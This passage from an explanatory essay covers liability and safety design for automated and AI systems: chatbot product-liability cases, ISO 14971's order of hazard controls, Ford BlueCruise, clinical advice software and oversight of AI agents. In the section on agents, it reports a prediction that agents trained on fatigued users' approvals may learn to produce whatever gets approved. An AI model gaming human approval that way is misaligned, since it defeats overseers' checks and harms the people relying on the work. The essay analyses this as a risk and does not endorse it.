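The rule on disclosure could matter in a case like Benavides. Tesla had assured the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Tesla had said it made a mistake and did not deliberately withhold the evidence.

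The rule on mandatory safety requirements could strengthen the AI Act's information duties. If a diagnostic program's instructions left out its known accuracy, a patient harmed by a wrong result might be able to rely on the presumption that the program was defective. However, those duties do not apply to most such programs until August 2028.

Under the directive, unlike under Florida law, a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. At the Florida jury's valuation of the damages, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less than American juries for pain and suffering.

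Information on its own is not a product under the new directive. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view of the old law in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive covers software, including chatbots, but the maker of a chatbot that gave the same advice might argue that the complaint was about the information rather than the software.

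### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have faced the same problem with printed advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate poisonous ones. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

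In 2020 another federal appeals court held that a formula for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and recommendations. A victim suing the maker of a risk score like VioGén's could face the same objection in New Jersey.

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to its chatbots. Her claims included failure to warn. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Her ruling does not bind other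 courts, and no jury heard the case because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

Under Conway's distinction, a claim over a single piece of wrong medical advice might fail for the same reason as the claim over the mushroom book. A failure-to-warn claim may have a better chance, because it concerns what the maker left out about the app. But in Benavides, Bloom cited Conway's ruling for the principle that a user who already knows the risk cannot blame a missing warning. A chatbot's maker could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The user could reply, as Bloom did to Tesla, that this describes the danger too generally. Someone may know that chatbots are sometimes wrong without knowing that this one often misses drug interactions.

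In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for defective design and failure to warn, among other claims. In its defence, OpenAI argued that he had misused ChatGPT and cited its terms of use, under which users must not treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025.

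Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design and failure to warn. It would also prevent developers from using contract terms to escape that liability. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

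## When should the system be changed instead of adding a warning?

Liability for a missing warning gives manufacturers a reason to add one, but a warning leaves the hazard in place, and the user still has to avoid it. Safety engineers therefore first try to remove the hazard by design, then add protection against what remains, and only then inform and train the user.

ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, requires this order. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* illustrates it with examples that include electrical equipment. The same steps can apply to the dosing program that kept using old laboratory results:

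| Step | Electrical equipment | Dosing program |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Put live parts where nobody can touch them | Recommend no dose without a recent kidney test |
| Add protection | Fit a cover against electric shock | Sound an alarm when the laboratory link fails |
| Inform and train | Warn of high voltage | Tell pharmacists to check the date of the results |

If the risk is still too high and the benefits do not outweigh it, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it.

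The line between protection and information is unclear for software. BSI counts alarms as protection, while the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, classes a pop-up about two interacting medicines as information. Both the alarm and the pop-up work only if somebody notices them and acts.

### The order in European and American law

The EU's AI Act follows the same order for high-risk systems. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires makers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. The duty covers only risks that a maker can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it does not cover a hospital's staff shortage.

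The article is less clear about misuse. Makers have to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse. But one paragraph requires measures only against risks that arise in intended use, while another refers to all the risks they have evaluated. A maker might cite the narrower paragraph to avoid redesigning a system that people predictably rely on too much.

American courts weigh a product's warnings against the designs its maker could have used. In the Texas Supreme Court case *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic named Roberto Martinez had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim. A label on the tyre told users never to do this and showed an exploding tyre throwing a worker into the air. Martinez also leaned over the tyre while inflating it, against another instruction, and it exploded.

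Martinez argued that a stronger bead, the steel-reinforced edge that holds a tyre to its rim, would have prevented the explosion. He did not claim that the warning was inadequate. Competitors had adopted the stronger bead by the early 1980s, and Goodrich did so in 1991, a year after it made his tyre.

The court upheld his compensation. It rejected an older rule that a product was not defective if it was safe for people who followed its warnings. *Restatement (Third)* instead requires a safer design where the maker can reasonably provide one and a warning would leave a significant risk. *Remove Child Before Washing* also describes an "obvious conflict" between the two rules. A warning still counts in the maker's favour, and the court accepted that the small number of reported accidents with this label might persuade many juries. A maker also does not have to adopt a design that makes the product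 useless or creates an equal danger elsewhere.

Martinez had just removed a 16-inch tyre from the same rim, so he thought the sizes matched. Even a user who knows an operating limit can break it by misjudging whether it applies.

### Ford's BlueCruise: a warning or a redesign?

Ford's BlueCruise controls a car's steering and speed while the driver supervises, and allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not brake for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. According to the NTSB's final crash report (2026), Ford designed it this way because the sensors might mistake a sign or bridge for a stationary vehicle, and sudden braking could endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the limit.

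In early 2024, two Ford drivers using hands-free mode at night hit stationary vehicles, one at about 75 mph in San Antonio and the other at about 72 mph in Philadelphia. Three people in the other vehicles died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes both crashes to drivers who failed to respond, partly because they relied too much on the system. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol and driving 27 mph over the speed limit.

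Ford could handle this weakness with a warning: "Above 65 mph, cruise control will not brake for stationary vehicles." This would cost almost nothing and fill a gap in the manual. But drivers would have to read it, remember it when driving that fast, and then watch the road, which the manual already tells them to do at all times.

Ford could instead cap the assisted speed at 65 mph. Drivers would not need to know about the weakness, because the cruise control would never operate at the speeds where it ignores stationary vehicles. The NTSB recommended federal guidelines that match maximum speeds to a system's capabilities, but it did not propose this cap.

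The cap has drawbacks too. The speed limit in San Antonio was 70 mph, so the car would be slower than much of the traffic, and some drivers would turn the assistance off. The cap might not have prevented the crash either, since the sensors must still recognise a stationary vehicle at lower speeds. Ford did not expect its separate emergency braking system to react in such conditions. Better detection would remove more of the hazard, and a recent US safety standard covers crashes of this kind.

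Monitoring the driver's attention adds protection. BlueCruise used a camera to track the driver's gaze and gave an alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds. At 75 mph, a car covers about 170 metres in that time. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so the San Antonio driver could keep looking away. The camera also could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB wants Ford to count accumulated glances and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. But stricter monitoring would produce more unnecessary alerts, and a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

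Collision Repair Mag reports that Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This reply does not address the NTSB's criticism of how Ford designed the system to work.

### Blocking, withholding and delaying advice

Software that advises professionals can also refuse to work outside its operating limits. Suppose a hospital considers blocking a diagnostic program for patients younger than those in its tests. If *q* is the share of advice that is wrong for these patients, blocking is worthwhile when

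*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*,

where *H* is the average harm from following wrong advice and *B* the average benefit from following right advice, both compared with the clinician deciding alone. If 30% of the advice is wrong and clinicians follow all of it, *H* has to be more than 2.3 times *B*. If a warning would already lead them to reject half of the wrong advice and none of the right advice, *H* has to be more than 4.7 times *B*. The better a warning works, the weaker the case for blocking. In practice, general disclaimers have often changed behaviour very little.

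A less drastic option is to withhold recommendations only when they are uncertain. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of views on AI that prescribes medicines, found that clinicians wanted the model to show the patient's data without a recommendation when it lacked relevant knowledge. When the case itself was uncertain, they preferred to see competing options with confidence scores.

Withholding advice can leave clinicians without help in the cases where they need it most. It also doesn't prevent errors the system makes with high confidence.

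Software can also show evidence before it makes a recommendation. In the thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) found that people relied too much on recommendations, particularly when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. Zhang then studied how pilots choose an airport when they have to divert a flight, and recommends supporting each step of that choice and introducing a recommendation only towards the end. A pilot might compare the weather and runways at several airports before seeing which one the software recommends.

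The work with pilots was mainly qualitative, so it does not show how many errors this approach would prevent. The approach also takes more time than reading a verdict, and delaying the advice can be a disadvantage when the system is usually better than the person, as in the GPT-4 experiment described earlier.

### Testing people and system together

To choose between such designs, a maker has to test how people perform with each one. Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the nursing experiment described earlier, want makers to test people and system together when the AI performs well, moderately and poorly (Ohio State University). In an invented example, operators get 80% of cases right on their own, and a maker compares two designs:

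| AI performance | Cases right with the verdict first | Cases right with the evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 92% | 90% |
| Mediocre | 81% | 82% |
| Poor | 50% | 74% |

A test that covered only cases where the AI performs well would favour putting the verdict first. If the AI's performance is good for 90% of cases, mediocre for 8% and poor for 2%, putting the verdict first also does better on average, at 90.3% compared with 89.0%. But if performance is mediocre for 10% and poor for another 10%, showing the evidence first does better, at 87.6% compared with 86.7%. A hospital might prefer to show the evidence first even when poor performance is rare, because those errors could all affect one group of patients or occur in the week when a data link fails.

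Joint tests require professionals' time and realistic errors, and the maker has to repeat them after major updates. They do not always need hundreds of people. Most of the Ohio State laboratory's projects have had 20 to 30 participants, though a test of that size could miss an uncommon mistake. Article 9 requires makers to test high-risk systems before release against measures set in advance, but it does not expressly require them to include operators in those tests.

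### The moral crumple zone

A person who oversees a system is supposed to protect others from its failures, but may take the blame for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator, who had only limited control over it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse blamed for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation.

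One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they acted on incorrect information, and managers had ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters.

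Elish also discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and had some chance to prevent the crash. The case is therefore better evidence that blame can concentrate on one person when several parties contributed than that operators are blamed for failures they could not prevent.

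Blame does not always fall on the operator. Elish points out that newspapers blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses, partly because investigators had traced the fault to the machine before the public heard about it. The jury in Benavides held both the driver and Tesla responsible.

An experiment with mock jurors offers some support for Elish's idea. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI, and 36% gave some to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. Some movement is unsurprising, because the fault had to go to someone.

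A more open design may also shift responsibility towards the operator. In *The Clinician's Veto*, respondents held an overseeing clinician more responsible for an outcome when the AI had reported low rather than high confidence. This is fair if the clinician had the time and authority to act on the doubt, but not if the hospital had provided neither.

### AI agents and the duty to check

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or making purchases, often with little supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that makers tell users to check this work, while the means to do so effectively are "virtually absent". Some companies make checking a contractual duty. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) quotes the terms of Sourcegraph, which makes coding tools: "You are solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs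 before use."

Mitchell and colleagues reason that people have to supervise an agent while it works, because reviewing its final output does not reliably reveal its mistakes and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. But the agent produces plans and actions faster than people can read them, so they approve one request after another with less and less attention. They also get less practice at the task, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. If makers then train agents on these approvals as a sign of success, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

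This position paper's evidence is uneven. Research on automation supports the concerns about attention and skill, but the evidence on agents is still early, and the training loop is a prediction. "Virtually absent" may also be too strong. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artefacts related to agents and found records of their actions much easier to inspect than points where people could intervene or ways to recover from errors. Some systems may have undisclosed controls. But a record alone helps a user mainly after harm has occurred.

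Mitchell and colleagues propose reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement. If an agent asked for approval 200 times a day and a proper check took one minute, the user would spend three hours and 20 minutes checking. If the agent asked only before deleting files, spending money or sending messages, there might be ten requests, which would take ten minutes to check. The other 190 actions would go ahead unchecked, so the maker would need to ensure they were easy to reverse, for example by letting the agent work on a copy of the files.

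The paper also suggests planting known errors to see whether users catch them, giving users breaks, and assigning oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. Someone using an agent at home, however, has no colleague to take over the checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring users is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge users' performance.

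Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections: users may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, better tools may make checking easier, and better-aligned agents may need less checking. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. They agree that better tools are necessary, but argue that tools cannot eliminate fatigue or an employer's pressure to approve quickly. They also doubt that training on people's preferences will solve the problem, because people often prefer fluent, agreeable output that discourages them from checking. Their first reply is weaker for agents that work only on reversible tasks, because users can judge the result afterwards, much as they judge a search result.

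### When a warning is the better choice

Makers cannot remove every limit through design. *Restatement (Third)* accepts this and treats adequate warnings as normally sufficient when no safer design is reasonable. Ausness's *Danger Is My Business* gives the example of prescription drugs, whose makers cannot change the chemistry to make them safer. A language model will likewise give some wrong answers however carefully its maker trains it. But its maker can keep changing the model and the software around it, so errors that were once unavoidable may become avoidable.

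General-purpose systems also have uses that no maker can foresee. Mitchell and colleagues make this point about agents, which are valuable partly because they are flexible. An agent's maker can still restrict particular actions, because deleting a file carries similar risks whether the user is writing a novel or keeping accounts. This does not work for a chatbot that only gives advice. Its maker could block every question about rashes, but that would also deprive people of correct answers, including people who cannot easily see a doctor. Specific warnings and links to good sources may be better in such cases.

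Ausness defends less safe products on grounds of personal autonomy, consumer choice, cost and performance. Safety features can make a product more expensive or less useful, and some adults reasonably prefer to do without them. This is a good argument for letting someone use a chatbot to plan a diet or a risky climb, as long as they know how unreliable it is.

The argument depends on disclosure, as Ausness recognises for optional safety equipment. Ford's drivers could not knowingly accept the 65 mph limit, because the manual did not mention it. The argument is also weaker when other people bear the risk. The three people who died in the BlueCruise crashes had not chosen the system, and a hospital patient rarely chooses the software that generates the nurse's recommendations.
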